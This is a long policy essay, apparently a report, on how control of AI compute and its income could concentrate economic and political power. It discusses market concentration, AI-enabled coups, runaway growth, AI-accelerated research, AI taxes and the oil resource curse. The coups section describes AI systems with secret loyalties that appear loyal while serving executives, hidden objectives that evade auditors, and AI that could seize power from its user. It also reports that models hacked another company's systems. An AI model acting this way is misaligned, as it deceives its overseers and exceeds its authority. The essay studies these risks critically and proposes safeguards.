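Finally, a company can enter another stage by buying all or part of a company already in it. Developers share open-weight models on the website Hugging Face. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra listed Nvidia among the site's investors, along with competing chip makers such as AMD and Intel. A chip maker that owned the whole site could make models run best on its own chips and see early which models were becoming popular. But developers could post their models elsewhere if the owner treated them badly, and a chip maker sells more chips when free models are plentiful.

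Combining two stages can also help customers. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make, and the chip maker and a cloud company each add 50% to what they pay. The customer then pays $225. A merged company that added 50% once would charge $150. Whether customers get that saving depends on how much competition the merged company faces.

### The case made in *Artificial Power*

AI Now asks whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, a question it thinks the usual debate about ChatGPT's usefulness misses. It argues that the belief that better AI requires ever more data and computing suits the companies that already have the most of both. Google, Meta and Microsoft built up these advantages before the current AI boom and used them to outspend or buy new competitors.

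The report argues that these companies also gain political support from predictions about AI. If human-level AI is close, and China might build it first, then subsidies look urgent and regulation looks dangerous. Cloud companies can profit from the resulting construction boom even if AI disappoints. Zingales makes a similar point about Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, which presented its interests as part of the effort to help people buy homes. A company can benefit from predictions it believes, so the benefit is not evidence that the predictions are false.

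AI Now also called AI a bubble and wrote that no profitable uses existed or were in sight. Its claim that the industry lacked steady revenue no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic each have annual sales in the billions of dollars. Those sales don't show that AI is profitable, but the political argument doesn't require it to be yet, because a company can pay for both its AI systems and its lobbying from an older business, such as advertising or cloud storage.

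AI Now describes the industry's power as entrenched but also inflated and "poised for disruption". If companies need government contracts and subsidies to cover the cost of AI, a government could weaken them considerably by withholding that money. A company funded entirely by private customers would be harder to restrain this way.

### Where concentration lies

Akimitsu compares the stages of AI production using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares, in percentage points. A market split equally among four companies scores 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a market with a single seller scores 10,000. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

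| Stage, with data as of July 2026 | Leading supplier's share | Index | Equivalent equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

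By this measure, the public debate focuses on the most competitive part of the industry. But the figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that programmers use to send requests to many developers' models. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between models, and the figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. Korinek and Vipra reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Neither figure measures the whole market today.

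Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated stages because they are abroad or controlled by states. An American court cannot create a second ASML or open a gallium plant in China. But the table has no index for AI chips. Akimitsu gives one firm's share of that market as 86%, which would add 86², or about 7,400, to the index. That firm is Nvidia, an American company subject to American antitrust law.

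### What industrial policy can reach

High concentration does not always mean high profits. Gallium, for example, is a negligible part of a chip's cost. If a $30,000 chip contained $1 worth of gallium, tripling the price would add only $2, but a lack of gallium could stop production. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with minerals like this is losing the supply. China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

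Other countries could produce more of these minerals. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has about 1% of the reserves, so geology does not explain its position. Western plants process about a third of the world's alumina, the aluminium ore product from which gallium comes, but recover almost none of the gallium. They could recover more without opening a mine. Private companies hesitate to invest because the dominant producer can cut prices until a newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A government can reduce this risk by promising to buy the output or guaranteeing a minimum price.

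Such help works better for gallium and silicon, which need only new plants and affordable electricity, than for rare earths and tungsten, whose refineries take years to build and whose substitutes perform much worse. Companies can also lobby for subsidies, so when the government pays for new chip factories or refineries, it may reduce dependence on a foreign supplier while giving domestic companies another reason to seek political influence.

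### Lower prices and rival lobbyists

Defenders of large companies reply that scale benefits customers. Within 20 months of GPT-4's release, OpenAI improved its models and cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%. Competition kept prices close to the cost of running the models. A competitor with enough money could also still enter the market. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding. Breaking up such companies could raise costs and slow progress.

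Low prices limit the rent a company can spend on politics, but they don't remove its influence over customers who cannot easily leave, and they may attract more such customers. How much power the company gains depends largely on whether prices are low because several companies are competing or because one is accepting losses until the others leave the market.

Large companies also oppose each other in politics. In 2025 Nvidia and Anthropic argued publicly over limits on American chip exports, with Anthropic for the limits and Nvidia against them. A law that helps a chip maker may hurt its customers, and since each side can pay for lobbyists, neither can count on getting its way.

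This protection weakens when companies' interests coincide. Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers all benefit from subsidies and quick permits for data centres. Zingales also warns that as companies grow and merge, their industry has fewer conflicting interests. If Nvidia owned the developers that buy its chips, it would have fewer opponents when it lobbied over chip sales.

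## The view that AI labour replaces the support money used to buy

The rulers and companies described so far turn money into power by paying people such as officers, officials and lobbyists. Those people can refuse an order, demand more or change sides, so even a very rich ruler has to keep many of them satisfied. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this dependence, because someone with enough compute could have AI systems do the work instead.

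Most of the argument depends on AI far more capable than today's. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at research, planning and military tasks, and it could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers.

### Turning money into labour

In her interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, Hadshar says AI will make it "much easier to turn money into labour". Drago and Laine make the same point about recruiting talent. Hadshar adds that AI would remove other limits: people may refuse work they consider wrong, organisations tend to reach a size beyond which extra staff add little, and a country's workforce takes decades to grow.

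A government can imprison workers, but it cannot use their skills without their help, so large projects have always needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, as Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. If AI systems could do the same jobs, strikes and resignations would have little effect, and a ruler would no longer need the people's taxes or obedience.

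In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a leader has to reward everyone in the winning coalition. Suppose that means paying 10,000 officers and officials $100,000 a year each, or $1 billion in total. If AI replaced all but 100 of them, the leader could pay those 100 ten times as much and have $900 million left for the AI. But each of them would be harder to replace, especially those who maintained the AI systems, and could use that to make demands.

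The leader would also depend on whoever supplied the compute, and a leader who rented it would be more exposed than one who owned it. In this view, an owner can use the compute directly and needs only enough income to keep it running, whereas in the other views the owner needs customers to turn it into income.

### How the need for support could disappear

A leader could replace human staff with AI systems trained to put the leader's instructions above the law. Forethought imagines armed forces rushing to buy AI-controlled robots because a rival power is doing the same. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. Even if nobody is planning a coup at that point, the head of state gains a force that may follow illegal orders, and can decide later whether to use it.

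An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies, who could have systems built to serve them while appearing to serve customers. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers have already trained AI systems with hidden objectives, but only basic ones that are easy to detect. Auditors might miss better-hidden objectives if a company denied them full access or had much more capable AI than they did.

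A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps claiming that wider access would be unsafe. They would have better strategic advice and faster weapons research than anyone trying to stop them. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Such a company would have far fewer employees who might object to its leaders' actions.

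Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson does on wealth and on people's ability to understand what is happening. She imagines an America that still holds elections, but where parties use AI systems to help select candidates, and the systems favour the companies that built them. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best benefits, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar calls the effect of AI on public understanding the least studied part of her argument and is unsure how well AI persuasion would work.

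### Soldiers, machines and obedience

Armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar finds this worrying because a military with little experience of vetting AI might have to buy it quickly in a crisis. She also thinks a coup would not require a fully automated army, since small forces have seized power before. Ten soldiers carried out a successful coup in Ghana in 1981, for example.

However, small groups succeed when the rest of the army decides not to resist, so these coups also depended on other people's choices. A leader with a partly automated army would still have to worry about what the human soldiers might do. Forethought's stronger claim, that a leader could manage without human supporters, holds only if AI replaces nearly everyone able to resist.

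Replacing human supporters with AI also requires systems that reliably obey. Shirin Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Such behaviour might make a leader hesitate to replace loyal soldiers with AI. But Forethought points out that systems can appear loyal when they are not. A leader might use them to seize power and then lose it to them, which would not help anyone else.

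Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can. It also recommends independent checks for hidden loyalties and a rule that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. It admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, and Hadshar adds that closer oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. Still, removing safeguards takes time and may alert opponents, so they could deter a leader who would act only if success looked easy.

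### How one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a route to power that requires no coup. If the leading country in AI grew fast enough, it could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. It could do this without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm, but other countries would have few ways to hold it to account.

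When all countries grow at the same percentage rate, their shares of world output stay the same. Davidson thinks growth after AGI could instead speed up as economies get larger. Today, extra output pays for more machines but does not quickly create more workers. With AGI and capable robots, a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

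He illustrates the idea with an equation in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k determines how strongly size affects growth. If k is 0.0005, an economy of 60 units starts out growing at 3% a year and one of 40 units at 2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Others' output | Others' growth rate | Leader's share |
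|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output a few months later, which no real economy could reach. Most of the change in output shares comes in the last few years. If shortages of energy or materials stopped the acceleration in year 20, the leader would have 69% of world output, a large share but far from total dominance.

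The effect also appears when both economies follow the same growth path, with one some years behind the other. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If the rival stays 14 years behind but output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead and produce 128 times as much.

A leader could also pull away without accelerating if it grew faster than everyone else. Suppose a country with 60% of world output grows by 30% a year while the rest grow by 20%. It starts with 1.5 times the others' combined output, and that ratio rises by about 8% a year (1.3/1.2). The country would reach 99% of world output when it produced 99 times as much as the others, which would take about 52 years. If everything happened ten times faster, it would take about five years. Other countries would then have much less time to catch up or retaliate, though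 the leader would still have to keep growing faster than them throughout.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

Countries grow partly by trading with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a larger trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or alliance needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the others and still outgrow them.

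He considers it plausible that AI could give the United States that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces about 25% of world output, or a third as much as all other countries combined. If that ratio also rose eightfold, its share would be about 73%. But Britain started from a tiny share and took four centuries, so its rise is weak evidence of how easily a country with 25% could reach 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half, but their combined share matters only if they act as a single bloc, and the loss of one large member would put them below the threshold.

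No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, for instance, the United States would have to learn to build the most advanced lithography machines itself. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Because everyone would lose equally, the leader would keep its share of total output, and it could recover quickly if growth was fast enough. It could also cut trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms. However, the losses might not be equal, and a leader that depended on a few foreign chokepoints might lose much more than its trading partners.

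Davidson also discusses why owners might hesitate to join a winning bloc. If 51 of 100 equal owners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join the first group might fear being excluded from the next. The risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

### How fast rivals could copy

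Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy what the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. AI companies also reveal a lot when they sell their products. For example, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it easier for others to build similar systems.

The leader's own companies would spread the technology further. An American developer could earn more by letting a German manufacturer use its AI than by refusing, and German factories would then build the new robots. If several American companies competed for the work, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. To stop the technology spreading this way, the US government would have to ban profitable sales, leaving Americans poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks a government is unlikely to do so unless a small group has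 seized it or an alliance wants to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

Some critics think he overestimates how much followers could copy from the leader. If AI made the leader's economy advance 100 times faster, foreign engineers might still need months to understand a new product, which would be obsolete by then. Leaks would become rarer once AI systems did the research and fewer people knew the secrets. These critics assume that the followers lack comparable AI. If followers could rent or build systems nearly as good, they could copy faster too. Companies such as ASML could also demand a large share of the gains, or wait for a second AI developer to catch up and offer better terms.

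Critics also question whether economic dominance would bring political control. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons. Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his argument. The economic leader might eventually develop technology that neutralised nuclear weapons, but rivals who saw this coming could use their weapons first.

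Davidson considers space a way to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system's resources would have far more energy than everyone else. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, shares would not change. But a country that held 90% of world output at that time could keep 90% after others caught up technologically. It is unknown whether the first country to arrive could claim more than its share.

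### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he still finds the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, which would give it nearly all the world's cognitive labour. It would then need factories, robots and power plants. He puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so a company spending even $1 trillion a year could not buy enough of it.

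The company would have to build machines that built more machines. If it began with $1 trillion of them and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the rest of the world has. If they doubled once a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion worth after the same nine months. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, doubling would take about a year. He later revised his view in the company's favour, because the AI available after a period of rapid self-improvement might design much faster machines.

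A company can coordinate more easily than a country and avoid sales that help its competitors. But it would need land, permits and electricity, all of which some government controls. That government would see a private organisation acquiring enough industrial capacity to build an army, and would have strong reason to stop it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A company is most likely to gain such a lead if its AI improves its own successors faster than competitors can follow. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI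 R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that companies may use AI to evaluate AI's work.

The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research is going. In September 2026 Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

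Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model informally estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that much of the time people save does not turn into faster progress. They may overestimate their gains, or the work may have to wait for something AI has not sped up.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one counts models Anthropic has not released. This supports part of Forethought's case, because a company's staff already use more capable AI than its customers can buy. Mowshowitz adds that a simple extrapolation puts AI that can build its successors without human help less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck to this, but outsiders cannot check that finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published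 report.

Doubling the pace of research is still different from starting a process that accelerates by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which more capable AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The paper measures capability with an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many tests. By its rough estimate, raising a model's score by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and developing them takes 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

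Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9%. One extra point would then lead to another 0.6 of a point, then 0.36, and so on until the effect faded, for a total of about 2.5 points. A loop below the threshold can therefore still speed up progress considerably. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, and warns that a self-amplifying process can also begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

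The threshold matters for Davidson's argument because above it, growth would accelerate by itself instead of depending on more chips and researchers. A developer six months ahead of its competitors would then gain a larger advantage from that lead as time passed, even if they followed the same path. The 9% estimate is uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and it predates METR's findings. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues think the figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

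They also explain how the loop could weaken. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at running a factory or a government. A developer could then lead in AI research without systems that could replace officials and soldiers. Research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If AI researchers became plentiful while chips remained scarce, a developer's lead would depend increasingly on how many chips it could obtain, and chip suppliers could charge it more or favour its competitors.

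## The view that competition and existing institutions will hold

All the arguments so far depend on someone keeping control of compute and its income for years. Sceptics, who don't form a single school, expect rivals, courts or voters to intervene first. Some critics of Drago and Laine stress that compute is a manufactured good. 80,000 Hours lists the strength of rivals and institutions among the objections to its own position, and several members of Congress have introduced bills to tax AI.

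### A factory rather than an oilfield

In the essay that grew into Drago and Laine's series, Drago wrote that AGI looks more like coal or oil than like the steam engine or the computer. Critics reply that an oilfield keeps most of its value whatever its owner does, whereas an AI owner's competitors are always trying to build a better or cheaper system. An AI owner who stopped investing and lived on the income would soon have little to sell.

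Suppose the chips in a data centre cost $10 billion and last five years. The data centre takes in $4 billion a year and spends $1 billion on electricity and staff, which leaves $3 billion. The owner can't treat this like oil money, because $2 billion of it has to be set aside each year for new chips. If investors expect a 10% return on their $10 billion, the remaining $1 billion goes to them, and there is no economic rent. The owner could earn rent only by charging more, and higher prices would encourage others to build data centres.

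Competitors' growth can weaken a developer's position more than wear on its own chips does. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on frontier systems has roughly tripled every year. If rivals' compute grew at that rate, a developer that started with the same compute as a rival and only replaced its old chips would have a third of the rival's compute after one year and a ninth after two.

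The essay *Compute Curse*, which its author labels "romantic speculation", compares compute with oil for a different reason: Dutch disease, in which a booming industry draws money and workers away from the rest of the economy. The essay argues that ever cheaper computing drew investors and talented engineers into software and away from fields such as biotechnology and materials. It also argues that AI researchers built larger models because the results were reliable and easy to fund, and neglected slower work that might have mattered more. None of this requires anyone to seize power, so the essay lends little support to the idea that AI income frees rulers from depending on their people.

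*Compute Curse* also considers the objection that compute, unlike oil, is manufactured. Much of the harm from oil comes from the money being unearned, while compute is the product of deliberate research and investment. *Compute Curse* questions whether this difference is as large as it seems, because Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips, looks like something any civilisation similar to ours would have produced. Even if that is true, it was not inevitable that any particular company would own the compute.

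The factory argument fails if competitors can't build the factories. Even a rival with plenty of money may have to wait for ASML's machines or TSMC's chips. Drago based his comparison on the high cost of AGI and the small number of companies that would control it, and both could be true of a manufactured good. Suppliers would then have more power because chips wear out. A ruler under embargo can keep pumping oil, but a ruler whose chips last five years, with a fifth due for replacement each year, would have only two-fifths of them left after three years without deliveries.

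Reinvestment may also be affordable. A company that earned $6 billion a year from the data centre in the example would have $2 billion left after paying for new chips and satisfying its investors. Weapons wear out too, and rulers have found ways to replace them. The need to reinvest makes an owner of compute more vulnerable than an owner of oil to a few years without income, but it doesn't stop a profitable owner from spending money on politics.

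### Rivals with something to lose

Compute has several powerful owners, and most of them would lose if one dominated the rest. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world output and that mature democracies almost never have coups. It expects people who hold power today, including voters and the media in democracies, to try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. More companies might also reach the frontier if progress depended less on expensive training and more on the compute used to answer each question.

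Companies that have a reason to block a rival may not act on it. Suppose four companies would each lose $2 billion if a fifth took over the market, and a legal and political campaign to stop it would cost $3 billion. The campaign would save them $8 billion in total, but no company would pay for it alone. If there were two companies and each stood to lose $4 billion, either would have reason to pay for it alone. However, two companies would also find it easier than four to agree to share the market instead.

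80,000 Hours imagines how rivalry might end. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds AI that can do research as well as human scientists. Chinese companies are months behind, so the American government puts all AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. Apex later wants to merge with a competitor, which would give the combined company 60% of the compute behind American AI systems. When the president proposes to block the merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails.

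In this story, fear of a foreign rival leads to the removal of domestic ones. The council also relies on Apex's AI systems for advice, so the officials who are supposed to oversee the company can't easily tell when the advice favours it. The argument from rivalry therefore holds only if competitors stay independent of each other and of the government, even when the government believes that combining them would make the country safer.

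### Taxing AI while governments still need workers

The United States, where many of the main holders are based, had courts, elections and an income tax long before it had AI companies. Some studies of oil states suggest that countries that were democracies before they had oil are better protected against its political effects. The American government also still depends on workers, because taxes on labour supply about three-quarters of federal revenue (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). If taxable wages fell by a third and nothing replaced the lost taxes, the government would lose about a quarter of its income, so it has a strong reason to find another source.

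*Position* explains how a token tax might work. The government would charge a percentage of what a developer bills for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so Greece could tax its residents' use of a model that runs in Texas. The developer would therefore gain nothing by moving its data centres to a country with low taxes. Developers with revenue below a threshold would pay nothing.

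The tax in *Position* would apply only to final consumption, exempting AI services sold to businesses so as not to discourage investment in AI. A value-added tax also spares business purchases, but it collects the money later, when the business sells to consumers. A tax on tokens alone might never collect it. If an insurer replaced its clerks with AI, for example, the tokens used to do the clerks' work could be exempt.

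Developers would have an incentive to underreport tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and many models produce reasoning that customers never see. *Position* proposes that the cloud company running the model first compare the developer's figures with its own records. If it can't verify them, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea taken from how Norway taxes oil. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings.

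The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to do the first two checks reliably. The cloud companies would also have a conflict of interest, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in AI developers, and Google sells its own models. A government would be relying on some of the main holders of compute to measure the tax that they and their partners owe. Companies that run open-weight models on their own chips would escape the cloud checks unless the government kept a register of advanced chips.

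A tax on computation would be easier to audit. But a developer that found a way to produce the same answer with half the computation would pay half the tax, even though the answer replaced just as much human work.

Old democratic institutions offer less protection in countries where the holders, and the government that defends them, are abroad. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, for example, the United States threatened them with tariffs. *Position* suggests that groups of countries such as the European Union could resist this pressure better than a single country could.

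### What Congress has proposed

Three Democratic members of the House of Representatives introduced a token tax in August 2026. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would owe the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies. Both rates rise when unemployment is above 5%, and continue to rise with it. With unemployment at or below 5%, a developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million. If it gave away enough free use that the tokens it processed were worth $20 billion, it would owe $400 million.

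Rep. Greg Casar's office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) adds that a company using an open-weight model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, which addresses one of the gaps in *Position*. Revenue from the tax would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* reports Casar's argument that a token tax works even if AI companies replace workers before turning a profit.

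But such a tax would do little to weaken the loop between money and power. If half of the developer's $10 billion in revenue were rent, a $300 million tax would take only 6% of that rent, and customers might bear some of the cost through higher prices. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes a bill from Senator Mark Kelly that targets rent more directly with a 50% tax on excess profits. A developer can avoid reporting a profit by spending its income on research and chips, but the bill also includes a tax on AI use that would reach such companies.

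Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI industry. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) reports that his bill would make AI companies with annual receipts of at least $200 million, including chip makers such as Nvidia, give newly issued shares to a public fund. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each of about 340 million Americans roughly $1,000 a year, rather than the $1,000 a month in Reason's headline. The fund could be worth much less once investors knew the government was taking half.

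OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public wealth funds, according to the bill text published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Under Sanders's proposed fund, a commission of seven presidential appointees would vote the government's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. In Chalfant (2026), published in *Debatable*, Senator Angus King objects that a government with a stake in a company has a "built-in conflict of interest" when it considers rules that might reduce the company's profits. The fund would spread the income widely, but it would also bring companies and the state together, which is how rivalry fails in the 80,000 Hours scenario.

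### Whether legislatures will act in time

None of these bills is law, and the existing tax system helps AI companies considerably. Ramzanali reports that the leading AI developers pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The government is therefore far from depending on AI revenue. The tax breaks are weak evidence of political capture, since some of them, such as early deductions for new equipment, are open to any company that invests heavily.

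Voters seem willing to change this. In a survey of battleground states that Ramzanali cites, 64% favoured new taxes on AI and large technology companies. The industry has prepared to oppose such changes. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the industry, began 2026 with $70 million, according to Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'*.

Timing may matter more than money. Congress has the most leverage now, while workers still supply most federal revenue, but CBS News notes that AI has not yet caused major job losses, so the need for a tax looks less urgent. The House bill would set low rates at first and raise them automatically if unemployment rose, so legislators wouldn't have to pass a new law in a crisis. However, the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, so a company with enough influence over the Treasury might escape it when it mattered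 most. 80,000 Hours also warns that AI could advance so quickly that elections come too late to have much effect.

### The safety case for concentration

80,000 Hours sets out, without endorsing it, the case that some concentration of control over AI might be worth accepting for the sake of safety. A developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety to release its models first. If only one organisation had AI that could help design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it. And if one country held all the power, great powers would no longer go to war with each other.

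Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 10% a year. If there were only one developer, with the same habits, the chance would be 2%, and without a race it might be more careful. But it would have no rival to expose its mistakes, and outsiders might be unable to correct them. Concentration would make a disaster more likely if the lone developer's risk rose above about 10%.

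80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better methods of controlling AI could reduce the same dangers. If shared safety rules halved the risk from each of the five developers, the total would fall to about 5% a year without giving anyone a monopoly. Independent audits of AI systems would help against accidents and secret loyalties. If a capability is too dangerous to release publicly, developers could share it with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors.

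Trying to become the only developer could also make the race worse, because a company that expects the winner to control everything has more reason to take risks than one that expects to share a market. The safety case is therefore stronger for keeping an existing monopoly than for creating one, and AI development currently has several leading companies in at least two rival countries. Common rules would require those countries to agree and to check each other's compliance. If they can't, a single developer might still be safer than an unrestrained race, provided someone could hold it to account.

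## Does resource income entrench rulers? The evidence from oil

No government has yet relied on income from AI, but many have relied on oil income for decades, and political scientists have studied the effects. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of these studies and judged three effects of petroleum to be well established. It makes authoritarian governments last longer, it increases some kinds of corruption, and it helps start violent conflicts in low- and middle-income countries, especially where the oil lies under the land of a marginalised ethnic group.

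Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition from dictatorship to democracy. Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps bring down democracies that are poor or have weak institutions.

Researchers know much less about why oil has these effects. In an earlier version of the review, of the same title, Ross (2013) wrote that researchers had reached no consensus on how or under what conditions oil strengthens rulers, or why most other minerals do not. Jørgen Andersen and Silje Aslaksen found that kimberlite diamonds, which companies mine from deep rock, also keep authoritarian rulers in office longer. Alluvial diamonds, which people can dig out of riverbeds with shovels, can shorten a ruler's time in office. A ruler can fence off a mine much more easily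 than a river, so this difference fits the idea that a resource is useful to its holder only if the holder can control it. But nobody has carefully tested this or any other explanation of why resources differ.

### Corruption and unearned money

Some of the best evidence on corruption comes from bank records. Andersen and three co-authors tracked deposits in tax havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands. When oil and gas rents rose in autocracies, deposits from those countries rose too. According to Ross, the researchers estimated that at least 8% of the rents ended up in tax havens. They found no similar link in democracies.

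In Brazil, Fernanda Brollo and colleagues studied towns whose federal grants jump when their population passes certain thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike, so a difference between them probably comes from the money. A 10% rise in grants raised the corruption that federal auditors detected by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the candidates for mayor were less educated. Like oil revenue, the grants gave town governments money without any need to tax residents.

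Rentier theory assumes that people watch their government more closely when they pay for it. Laura Paler tested this in a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers monitored public officials more after experiencing a tax, but not after experiencing a windfall. Comparisons between countries also give the theory some support, but Ross calls the correlations somewhat fragile, perhaps because governments conceal or misreport their oil revenue.

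### Does oil cause dictatorship, or dictatorship cause dependence on oil?

A country may depend on oil because its government has prevented other industries from developing. A common measure of dependence divides a country's oil exports by its GDP. Suppose two countries each produce $10 billion of oil a year. One has an economy of $200 billion and uses most of its oil, exporting $2 billion, or 1% of GDP. The other has an economy of $20 billion and exports $8 billion, or 40% of GDP. If bad government has kept the second country poor, its dependence on oil is a result of bad government, and a study comparing the two countries could mistake that dependence for the cause of the bad government.

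Many later studies avoid this problem by measuring the value of the oil produced per person. A government can still influence exploration and extraction, but Ross argues that this would bias the results against finding a resource curse, because companies are reluctant to invest under undemocratic or unstable governments. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries. If oil had no political effect, dictatorships should therefore have less recorded oil wealth than democracies.

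This reply addresses the possibility that dictatorship leads to oil production, but not the possibility that the countries with the most oil would have been dictatorships anyway because of their history, social structure or neighbours.

### Comparing countries with their own past

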